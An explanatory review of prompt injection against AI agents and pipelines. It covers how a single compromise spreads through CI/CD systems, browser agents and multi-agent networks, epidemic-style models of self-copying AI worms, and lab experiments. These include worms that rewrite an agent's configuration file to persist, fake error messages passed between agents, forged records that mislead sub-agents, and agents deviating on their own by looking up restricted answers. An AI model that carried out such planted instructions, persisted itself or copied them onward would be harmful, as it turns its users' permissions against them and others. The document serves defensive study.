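# Prompt injection in automated AI pipelines: how one compromise spreads and who is responsible

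## What prompt injection is and how one compromise becomes many

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. An outsider plants text where the model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. If the model is a chatbot that can only reply, the usual result is a bad answer. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, can do more harm because it can carry out the instruction. Software companies now use agents to sort bug reports, write code and release new versions, and private users let them browse the web while logged in to their accounts. The harm can spread from a compromised agent to other systems and organisations that trust the system it runs on.

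An agent works in a loop. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of the tools, for instance to open a web page. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads the whole text again before writing its next call. These results can include material that no one has checked. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches for hotels, finds a blog that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, then downloads and runs the code library that the blog recommends. The makers of ordinary software can list and inspect its components before release, but the travel agent assembles its components while it runs, including, in this case, a library supplied by a stranger.

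### One stream of text

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that such a fix can't be applied to language models. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both the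 scoring request and the hidden instruction in the same sequence.

Developers do label the parts of the stream, using special markers to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give the user more authority than a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how those labels affect the model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. In that conversation, how the text sounded mattered far more than its label. The average probability that the probes assigned to the model's own reasoning being reasoning was 85% with the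 correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's words.

Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also ran something closer to a causal test. When they reworded one type of planted text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

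The best current models resist most attempts. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The chance was 9.2% against the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

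These numbers depend on the attacker, though. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark and 4.8% on the version in the Fable 5.1 card, which has 670 more attacks. In a harsher test on coding tasks, an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each got past Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. Extra detectors reduced that to 18. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely have such advantages. Still, a low failure rate does not provide the boundary that a parameterised query does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not expect such a boundary soon. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as comparing prompt injection to scams, which nobody is likely ever to eliminate.

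### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. Security researchers had this case in mind when the term appeared in 2022, and the harm was mostly limited to what one user could do in their own session.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user. Companies had just begun to connect models to search engines and email, so an attacker could leave instructions where a model would later find them. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection and tried it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. They argued that when a model retrieves text, processing an untrusted page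 is much like running untrusted code.

Researchers also saw early on that prompt injection could spread. An instruction planted in an email could cause a model that reads and sends messages to pass the instruction on, so the email would spread like a computer worm. An application could also write the instruction into memory that it shares with other applications. In 2023 few products gave models enough freedom for this to matter much, but many do now.

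Almost everything that follows concerns the indirect form, and some definitions cover only that form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as crude as a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, but the most effective recent ones resemble the tricks that con artists play on office staff. One example from 2025, an email made to look like routine company business, worked in half of the tests. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little to flag in such a message, because it would have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

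### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the fault underlying prompt injection the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

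Hardy argued that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own key to the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply a key for the debugging output. No customer had a key to the billing file, so the trick would fail.

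An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's permissions is in the compiler's position, but the remedy carries over only in part. The remedy worked because a programmer could write down whose authority the compiler was using for each thing it did. An agent's next action comes from the user's words and the stranger's together, with no record of which led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do. One rule he passes on is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule is attractive, but an assistant that loses access to the calendar whenever it opens an email from outside is much less useful.

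Hardy also asked who was to blame and found it surprisingly hard to say. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated and sensible reason.

### Two ordinary pipelines

A pipeline is a series of automated steps in which each step accepts the output of the one before. Take a software project that develops its code in public, where anyone can file a bug report on the project's page. The project has a CI/CD system (the letters stand for continuous integration and continuous delivery), which tests, builds and releases the software automatically whenever the code or the page changes. Each automated job in that system is a workflow, with its own trigger and its own permissions. The steps might run like this:

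1. A new bug report triggers a workflow that starts an agent. The agent reads the report, searches the code for a likely cause, adds a label and posts a reply.
2. Another workflow builds the product from the current code every night.
3. A release workflow uploads the finished package to a package registry, a public catalogue from which other developers' computers download software components.
4. Many of those computers check for new versions and install them without asking anyone.

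The upload in step 3 requires a credential, a secret such as an access token that lets whoever holds it act as its owner. The agent in step 1 doesn't need that token but may be able to get it anyway, perhaps because the maintainers gave every workflow the same secrets, or because the release workflow reuses stored files that a less protected workflow can change. A stranger who is only allowed to file bug reports can then influence what the project's users install. An attack on Cline, a widely used coding agent, followed roughly this route in 2026.

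The other pipeline belongs to one person, who uses a browser agent and has logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. When someone logs in, the site stores a credential in the browser and then treats requests from that browser as the user's own. Browsers normally keep sites separate, so a shop's page cannot read the email in the next tab, but an agent that works across tabs can read the page and then open the email. If the page contains hidden instructions, the agent might forward the user's emails or drain the bank account, the two outcomes Fortune mentions. Anthropic notes that any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain such instructions, and that a compromised agent can take many actions, from filling in forms to downloading files. If it sends a message from a work account, colleagues will see a sender they trust, and some of them may have agents reading their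 email too.

OpenAI analyses such cases by looking for a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability an attacker could use to do harm. In the software project, the source is the bug report and the sink is the route to the publishing token. For the browser agent, nearly the whole web is a source, and each logged-in account adds a sink. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from the first compromised component, and permissions set before the attack determine most of it.

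### Chains, fan-out and common causes

One successful injection can turn into many compromises in three ways, which behave quite differently.

In a chain, each step accepts the previous step's output without checking it. The bug report redirects the agent, the agent alters something that the release workflow relies on, and the release workflow publishes the result. A single step that checks its input can stop the attack. Because every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. Suppose that a planted report succeeds against one agent in ten, and that one project in five has left a path from the agent to the release. An attacker who picks projects at random then succeeds once in fifty attempts on average. But bug reports are free to file, so an attacker can easily make fifty attempts.

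A compromise fans out when one output goes to many recipients. Once the project has published a bad release, the number of victims depends on how many computers install it. The attack no longer depends on fooling a language model, because those computers receive ordinary malicious software from a trusted supplier.

In a common-cause failure, many deployments share a weakness, so the same attack works on all of them without passing from one to the next. Anthropic describes one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it. SQL injection shows how large such a failure can become. Websites adopted databases faster than they adopted safe ways of querying them, and about a decade of breaches followed. David C fears a repeat as companies build language models into most of their applications. Buying models from different suppliers may help less than one would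 hope, since Gray Swan was able to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected because they transferred well between models.

A shared weakness also makes it more likely that many companies are breached at once, even if the average number of breaches stays the same. If 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance that a certain attack succeeds, the expected number of breaches is ten. If their failures are independent, about ten companies are breached, and a hundred at once is practically impossible. If they all depend on exactly the same weakness, there is a 99% chance that none is breached and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. Real deployments fall somewhere in between, because companies that use the same model still give it different tools and permissions.

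The term "systemic" is often applied too broadly to these failures. In finance it refers to a threat to the working of the system as a whole, beyond the losses of any one firm. By that standard, a chain that stays inside one company is an ordinary breach with several steps. Fan-out from a component on which a large part of an industry depends is systemic, and so is a common-cause failure across many organisations that cannot easily substitute for one another. A chain can also become systemic if it leads to fan-out or keeps itself going from agent to agent. To keep itself going, it needs a reproduction number above one, meaning that each compromised agent compromises more than one new agent on average.

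The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The classification therefore depends on the model, not on how a deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its permissions, has connected it to other systems. A small, cheap model that sorts bug reports for a popular package would normally fall outside the classification, however many computers install that package.

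## Mathematical models of how a compromise spreads

An attacker who can file one bug report can usually file hundreds. Suppose each hostile report redirects the agent with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n reports fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks, p is 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 200 hostile reports succeeds is about 63%.

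Real attempts are rarely independent. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes test results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 15 would have been about 38%. Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 operating a computer through its screen show a larger gap. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks, and 2.25% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, about 99% of the tasks would have been compromised at least once. Only four of the 14 were, with an average of about 16 successes each.

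This is probably because p varies between targets. Suppose one target in ten has a weakness that an attack exploits 5% of the time and the other nine are immune, so the average p is 0.5%. An attacker who sends 200 inputs to one randomly chosen target has about a 10% chance of success. Sending one input to each of 200 random targets raises the chance to 63% again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws the same distinction for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own safety rules. The simple formula holds with the average p when each attempt uses a new, randomly drawn harmful request. When all attempts use the same request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of n. Experiments discussed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fit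 a power law of this kind. The formula is therefore about right for an attacker who sends inputs to many projects, but it overestimates the risk to a single project under repeated attack.

An estimate of p can also be too optimistic, because attackers improve. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate against Sonnet 5 on the same 40 coding tasks rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. The value of p therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a figure measured with last year's attacker may be badly out of date.

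### Blast radius as reachability

Engineers can draw a pipeline as a graph, with a point for each component and an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives some control of B. An arrow exists if B accepts A's output without checking it, or if A holds a credential that lets it act on B. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach by following arrows from the entry point.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A triage agent reads bug reports for a software project, and the project has these connections:

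- The triage agent can write to a shared file store, and the release workflow reuses files from that store.
- The triage agent posts summaries in the team's chat. A review agent reads the chat and can approve code changes, which the release workflow then builds.
- The release workflow holds the publishing token, and 4,000 customers' computers install whatever it publishes.

An attack that starts in one bug report can reach all 4,000 computers. Removing the triage agent's write access to the file store would not prevent this, because the attack could still reach them through the chat. Removing the token from the release workflow, so that a person has to inspect and publish each release, would prevent it, provided that the person actually checks the release.

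Reachability describes the worst case and ignores how likely each step is. Suppose that, once an attacker controls the triage agent, the route through the file store works 20% of the time and the route through the chat works 5% of the time, independently. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%, so on average the attacker compromises 960 of the 4,000 computers. Closing the file store route cuts that average to 200, so the repair is worth making even though the attacker can still reach the computers through the chat.

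Yang and colleagues point out that agents tend to add arrows. Deployers often give them broad, long-lasting credentials so that they can finish their tasks, and an agent's output can later return as its input. In the example, the review agent might comment on bug reports that the triage agent then reads. Ordinary software dependencies don't form such loops. A loop lets a compromise return to a component that someone has just cleaned, although it adds nothing to the list of reachable components. Modelling this reinfection requires tracking infection and recovery over time, as epidemiologists do.

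### The AgentWorm projection

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs personal agents and connects them to messaging apps. In the laboratory, the attack succeeded between 40% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. They then projected its spread through 40,000 agents, about the number of OpenClaw installations in use.

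In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent contacts k others, each contact succeeds with probability a, and operators clean a share g of the infected agents, which can catch the infection again. Zhang and colleagues convert these per-cycle figures into continuous rates: b = ln(1 + ka) for infection and c = −ln(1 − g) for clean-up. Let x be the infected share of all agents. It grows at the rate bx(1 − x), since only contacts with uninfected agents matter, and shrinks at the rate cx. In the long run the two balance, so b(1 − x) = c, and therefore

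x = 1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + ka).

With k = 5 and the most resistant model (a = 0.40), cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle leaves about 95% of agents infected in the long run. Cleaning 50% per cycle leaves 37% infected, or 58% with the least resistant model. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that clean-up alone cannot prevent ecosystem-wide compromise.

Zhang and colleagues' own formula contradicts that conclusion. The infected share falls to zero when ln(1 + ka) = −ln(1 − g), or ka = g/(1 − g), and the infection dies out whenever ka is below that value. In each cycle, one infected agent becomes 1 + ka infected agents, and a share 1 − g of them are left infected after clean-up. With k = 5 and a = 0.40, one becomes three, so operators have to clean more than two-thirds of infected agents per cycle to make the infection shrink. Their chart also shows an infection dying out when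 agents have one contact per cycle and operators clean half of the infected ones.

The share that operators must clean in each cycle is ka/(1 + ka):

| Contacts per cycle (k) | a = 0.01 | a = 0.40 | a = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 29% | 46% |
| 5 | 5% | 67% | 81% |
| 50 | 33% | 95% | 98% |

Whether two in three is realistic depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't fix. An automatic scanner might manage it if a cycle lasts a week, but people certainly can't if it lasts a few minutes.

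The timing of clean-up also matters, and it gives the pessimists a better argument than the one in the paper. The formula lets clean-up catch newly infected agents before they have had a full cycle of contacts. If every newly infected agent instead gets one full cycle first, the number of infected agents multiplies by 1 − g + ka per cycle, at least while infections are rare. With ka = 2, it doubles each cycle even if operators clean every older infection. Zhang and colleagues would then be right whenever ka is above one. To stop the spread, operators would have to reach an agent before it sent its first infected message, or else lower k or a.

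Zhang and colleagues also call ka the reproduction number, which can mislead because ka counts new infections in only one cycle, while an agent may stay infected for many. With one contact per cycle, a = 0.63 and 5% clean-up, ka is well below one, but the formula still gives a long-run infected share of about 90%.

### Uneven networks

The projection assumes that an infected agent is equally likely to contact any of the other 39,999. Most real agents deal with the same few colleagues, customers and group chats. This slows an infection down, because infected agents soon make many of their contacts with agents that already have it. Hubs, which are agents with far more contacts than most, speed it up, and they can sustain an infection that would die out if every agent had the average number of contacts.

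Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive the threshold for uneven networks in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They model agents passing on a false claim, whereas AgentWorm passes on instructions, but the mathematics is much the same. The threshold depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of who can message whom, which measures how fast an infection multiplies in the best-connected part of the network.

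The largest eigenvalue can be far from the average number of links in a star-shaped network, where one assistant exchanges messages with 100 others that have no other contacts. The average is about two links per agent, but the largest eigenvalue is 10. The hub can infect 100 agents and each of them can infect only the hub, so the factor is 100 over two steps, or 10 per step. If each link passes on the infection with probability 0.2, the estimated reproduction number is 0.4 using the average and 2 using the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue calculation somewhat overstates the danger because it ignores that an infected hub must be clean before it can be infected again.

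Adding links between agents increases spread when each agent copies every message to everyone it knows. If each agent instead sends a fixed number of messages, such as ten a day, extra links only divide the same exposure among more neighbours, and Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold then no longer depends on the density of the network. They also ran a small test of the first case with six copies of the model grok-4.3. When they raised the number of links per agent from two to five, the average number of agents that directly adopted a false claim rose from 0.67 to 1.67, while the share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed at a third.

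Cutting links between agents can also reduce accuracy, because agents use them to check each other's work. In Niu and colleagues' calculation, agents that are each right 65% of the time need 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. If agents adopt false claims readily enough, no network can both reach that accuracy and stay safe from runaway errors.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides a check on the assumption of even mixing. In its larger simulations, 30 assistants worked for different people and were connected only by the files those people exchanged. Agents infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Of all infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Each estimate of the reproduction number is based on only 19 to 30 early infections, and a single agent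 that infected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

If those figures are roughly right, containment looks more feasible than in the AgentWorm projection. Randomly blocking a share 1 − 1/R of transmissions brings the reproduction number R down to one. That share is 23% for R = 1.3 and 52% for R = 2.1. Checking the files of the most widely read agents first should be more efficient. But in the simulations, infected files stayed in circulation and could reinfect a cleaned assistant, which the AgentWorm formula doesn't account for. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's 60 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Operators who clean the agents but not the files would therefore reduce the spread less than the formula predicts.

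Predicting which networks are dangerous is also hard. Across 36 smaller simulated groups, half set at work and half in private life, measures such as the number of links had almost no correlation with how far the infection spread (between −0.05 and +0.07). These groups had at most 12 members, so they are a weak test of a theory about large networks.

### How a failure starts, spreads and ends

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, separates three processes that a single infection rate can combine. The study is about agents that go wrong on their own, for instance by looking up restricted answers instead of solving the problem. An attacker could start the same process deliberately with a prompt injection.

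An agent may start to deviate during any of its decisions. If each decision independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deviation, and a company's agents make a million decisions, the chance of at least one deviation is about 63%. Other agents may then adopt the behaviour when it reaches them in a message or a shared file. An affected agent may later correct itself, or someone may isolate or reset it.

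The reproduction number here is dq, where d is the number of hand-offs that an affected agent makes before correction and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. Suppose that an agent makes three hand-offs a day and goes uncorrected for two days on average, so that d = 6. If q is 10%, the reproduction number is 0.6. Below one, the expected size of a cascade, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − dq), which is 2.5 agents in this case. At q = 15% it is ten agents, and just above 16.7% it has no limit in the model. (These inputs are invented.)

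The split matters for choosing defences. Halving the rate of first deviations halves the number of cascades but doesn't change their size. Lowering q from 15% to 10% cuts the average size of a cascade to a quarter. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that making first deviations rarer deals with only part of the risk. In their benchmark, agents that rarely did harm on normal tasks often continued a harmful course of action they inherited.

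Wu and colleagues also distinguish communication paths that exist from paths that agents use. Reachability counts every path that exists, so a blast radius can include routes that no agent takes. An epidemic model needs the rate at which agents actually communicate, which is much harder to determine.

### Shared models and algorithmic monoculture

Many organisations can fail together without contagion. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with a 1% risk each, the expected number of failures is ten whether the risks are independent or come from a single shared flaw. But the shared flaw creates a 1% chance that all of them fail at once. If the risks are independent, that chance is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, or 10<sup>−2000</sup>, and the number of failures will nearly always be between about three and 20.

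Even a small shared risk accounts for nearly all of the chance that every company fails at once. If 0.9 percentage points of each company's risk come from its own mistakes and 0.1 points come from a flaw in a model they all use, the expected number of failures is still about ten, but the chance that they all fail at once rises to about one in a thousand.

Shared flaws also weaken checks inside a single company. Suppose that one agent reviews another's work and each misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 5% do. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 2.6% get past both, about ten times as many as when the misses are independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which defeats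 the purpose of having several. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in companies that use one model to write software, defend it and test it. A flaw that the model tends to overlook can pass all three stages. The same paper cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on a common system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers and lenders that screen applicants. They proved that if everyone adopts the same algorithm, the group's decisions can get worse overall, even without a sudden shock and even when that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone. The result concerns the quality of hiring and lending, so it doesn't transfer directly to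 security, but the incentive problem does. Each deployer has good reason to choose the most reliable model, and none of them bears all the harm that results when everyone chooses it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether shared components make the same people lose out repeatedly. Shared training data appeared to have that effect. Results for shared foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for their own products, were more mixed and depended on how developers adapted the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) interprets the study as support for the "component sharing hypothesis", that common components lead to common failures. All this research concerns accidental errors. An attacker searches for the flaw that works on the most targets, so failures are probably more correlated under attack.

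If deployers diversify across models, a flaw specific to one model can no longer affect all of them, but the expected number of compromises may rise. Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against its closest rival. If 1,000 deployers all used Fable 5.1 and faced those odds, the expected number of compromises would be ten. If half of them switched to the rival, it would be 51. The increase is this large because the gap between the two models is so wide. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so some diversity may not reduce accuracy. It is unclear whether equally robust models also fail to different attacks.

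### What field data would have to supply

These models show what follows from a set of assumptions. They are enough to refute the claim that no rate of clean-up could stop a worm, and they show which quantities would change the answer most. Forecasting an outbreak would require measuring those quantities in systems in real use, but so far the main ones come from laboratory tests or guesses. Zhang and colleagues measured a on test machines but assumed k and g. They expect real spread to be slower, because real channels are full of other messages, people may notice odd requests, and not every operator keeps the default settings. Wu and colleagues list contact rates, recovery rates and the reproduction number among the things their experiments could not establish. These gaps matter because, in the table above, the clean-up that operators need at a = 0.40 ranges from 29% to 95% per cycle, depending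 on whether an agent has one contact or 50.

Operators could collect much of this from ordinary logs if those logs recorded which agent read whose output, when an infection began and when someone removed it. Common-cause risk is harder to measure because it produces so few events. If 1,000 deployers faced independent yearly risks of 1%, a decade would bring about 100 compromises, enough to estimate the rate. If the whole risk came instead from one shared flaw with the same yearly probability, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no compromises in that decade.

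## Laboratory experiments on spread between agents

In 2024, before many people used agents, researchers began testing whether an attack could spread from one agent to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm that spread by email among AI assistants and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. They wrote an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up related ones whenever it drafted an email, and filled its mailboxes with messages from the archive of Enron, the energy company. When the assistant looked up an email containing the worm, the model tended to copy the worm's instructions into the draft, along with private details from other messages. With 20 messages looked up per draft, about one reply in five could carry the worm to a new mailbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)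 points out that the attack depends on an application that stores and retrieves messages automatically, and that the experiment shows such an attack is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested chains of agents in which only the first agent read outside documents. When each agent saw only what earlier agents passed on, a planted instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could travel further. The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instructions more accurately once compromised. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that talked to one another. When the hostile text also inflated the score that agents used to decide which memories to recall, the infection reached every agent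 within about 11 turns; otherwise it soon died out.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a doctored picture instead of text. An agent with the picture in its album tended to choose it for its next conversation. Both agents then produced harmful replies, and the other agent kept a copy of the picture. In a simulation of a million agents chatting in random pairs, one picture infected nearly all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. This was an extreme case, because every agent ran the same small open model, LLaVA-1.5. According to their equations, the infection dies out if an agent's chance of recovering in each round is at least half the chance that the picture infects an agent receiving it. The factor of a half arises because the picture passes only from the agent asking questions to the one answering, and each agent asks in half of its chats.

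In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied systems in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents. They disguised hostile content as an error message. The sub-agent that read it reported the "error" to the orchestrator, which treated the report as genuine and had another agent carry out the supposed fix, which ran the attacker's program. When delivered through a web page, the attack worked 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. GPT-4o never complied when a user asked openly for the same kind of harmful action, but the web attack succeeded against systems using GPT-4o 58% to 90% of the time. The researchers call this laundering, because the attacker's request gains credibility when a trusted agent relays it. They report that ordinary indirect injection succeeded at most 1% of the time, but the comparison favors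 the new attack, which they wrote for these systems, while the ordinary injections came from three existing templates.

All four experiments used models that are now at least two years old, and current models resist injected instructions much better. Laundering could still work despite that improvement, because the orchestrator never receives the original untrusted text and so cannot recognise the injection in it.

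### A forged record and a weaker reader

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested a form of laundering on two current coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In both, a strong model can send sub-agents to search through files, and the sub-agents often run on a cheaper model.

The researchers made up 180 facts, such as which of two people had designed something, and put a record of each into a folder among other files. They then added a forged record that supported the wrong answer, leaving the genuine one in place. A careful reader could notice that the forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and that it lacked a reference line found in every genuine record. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the system gave the right answer without the forgery and the wrong one with it.

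Wang and Mannby used both products unmodified but made the strong model delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by telling it to delegate in Codex. Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows the number of failures in 180 runs for four kinds of forgery: an official-looking correction, a note signed by a senior archivist, several later sources repeating the false claim, and a combination of all three. A dash marks a test they did not run.

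| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak sub-agent | Strong model with strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combination | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combination | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
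| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The second row shows the effect most clearly. Claude Code was wrong once when Opus 5 read the files itself and 75 times when it relied on Haiku's report. Delegating to a second copy of Opus 5 caused no failures, and neither did delegating to Haiku when the folder contained no forgery. The failures therefore come from having a weaker model read the evidence, and delegation by itself does little harm. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern when they tested repeated false claims in a simpler program they wrote. Strong models working alone failed in none of 540 runs, compared with 553 of 900 with weaker sub-agents and 11 of 540 with equally strong ones.

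Part of the explanation is that the sub-agent often omits the warning. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 then accepted the false answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the warning. It also did so in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included it, so some of the mistakes were its own. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation also gives the orchestrator fewer chances to check, since it took about half as many steps with tools when it delegated. The missing warning can't fully explain the failures, because with the archivist's note it made no clear difference to the failure rate.

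The paper's title overstates its results. The combined forgery caused 136 errors when Haiku worked alone but only 75 in the whole system, so the strong orchestrator prevented nearly half of them. A strong model can also fail without any sub-agent, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in 172 of 180 runs with the forged correction. The abstract omits this result and reports that strong models working alone made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but that count covers only the tests in which they did well. Across all the forgeries with the two flaws, including those in the researchers' own program, the strong models failed alone in 331 of 1,980 runs, or about one in six. Wang and Mannby explain in the body of the paper that a weak sub-agent adds risk only where the strong model would have caught the forgery.

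Both products resisted a planted file that gave explicit instructions to AI readers. The attack that worked used false information with no command in it, and it failed in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with a quick search. When the researchers repeated a test on the same fact, the outcome changed 13% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. Because they forced the strong models to delegate, the experiment doesn't show how often either product would hand such a question to a weaker model on its own.

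In a separate simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacking agent misled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that writes the final answer from others' reports. Five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases in which the attacker had fooled the worker. The aggregators saw only the report and had nothing to check it against, so a careful person in the same position would have made the same mistake. When the aggregators could also see the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases, even though the workers were as misled as before.

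Simpler precautions also helped in a small test on a real coding agent. The system failed in 15 of 40 runs without protection, in three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and in one when the researchers warned that the files might be unreliable. A warning is easy to add, but 40 runs are too few to tell which precaution is better, and an attacker who knew about the warning could write a more convincing forgery.

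### The AgentWorm experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a complete worm could spread among OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw loads each agent's standing instructions from a configuration file at the start of every session, and the agent can edit this file. The worm is a message that persuades an agent to add the attacker's instructions to the file. After that, the agent carries out the attacker's task whenever it starts and sends the worm to other agents in shared chats. The projection for 40,000 agents uses the success rates measured in this experiment.

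The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an unmodified copy of the program, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three attacker's tasks. An infected agent could send its target a link to a web page, recommend a skill, or put the instructions directly into a chat message. The tasks were to gather information about the computer, waste its resources, and fetch further orders from the attacker. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions reached the configuration file, ran after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's reply to a harmless message. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

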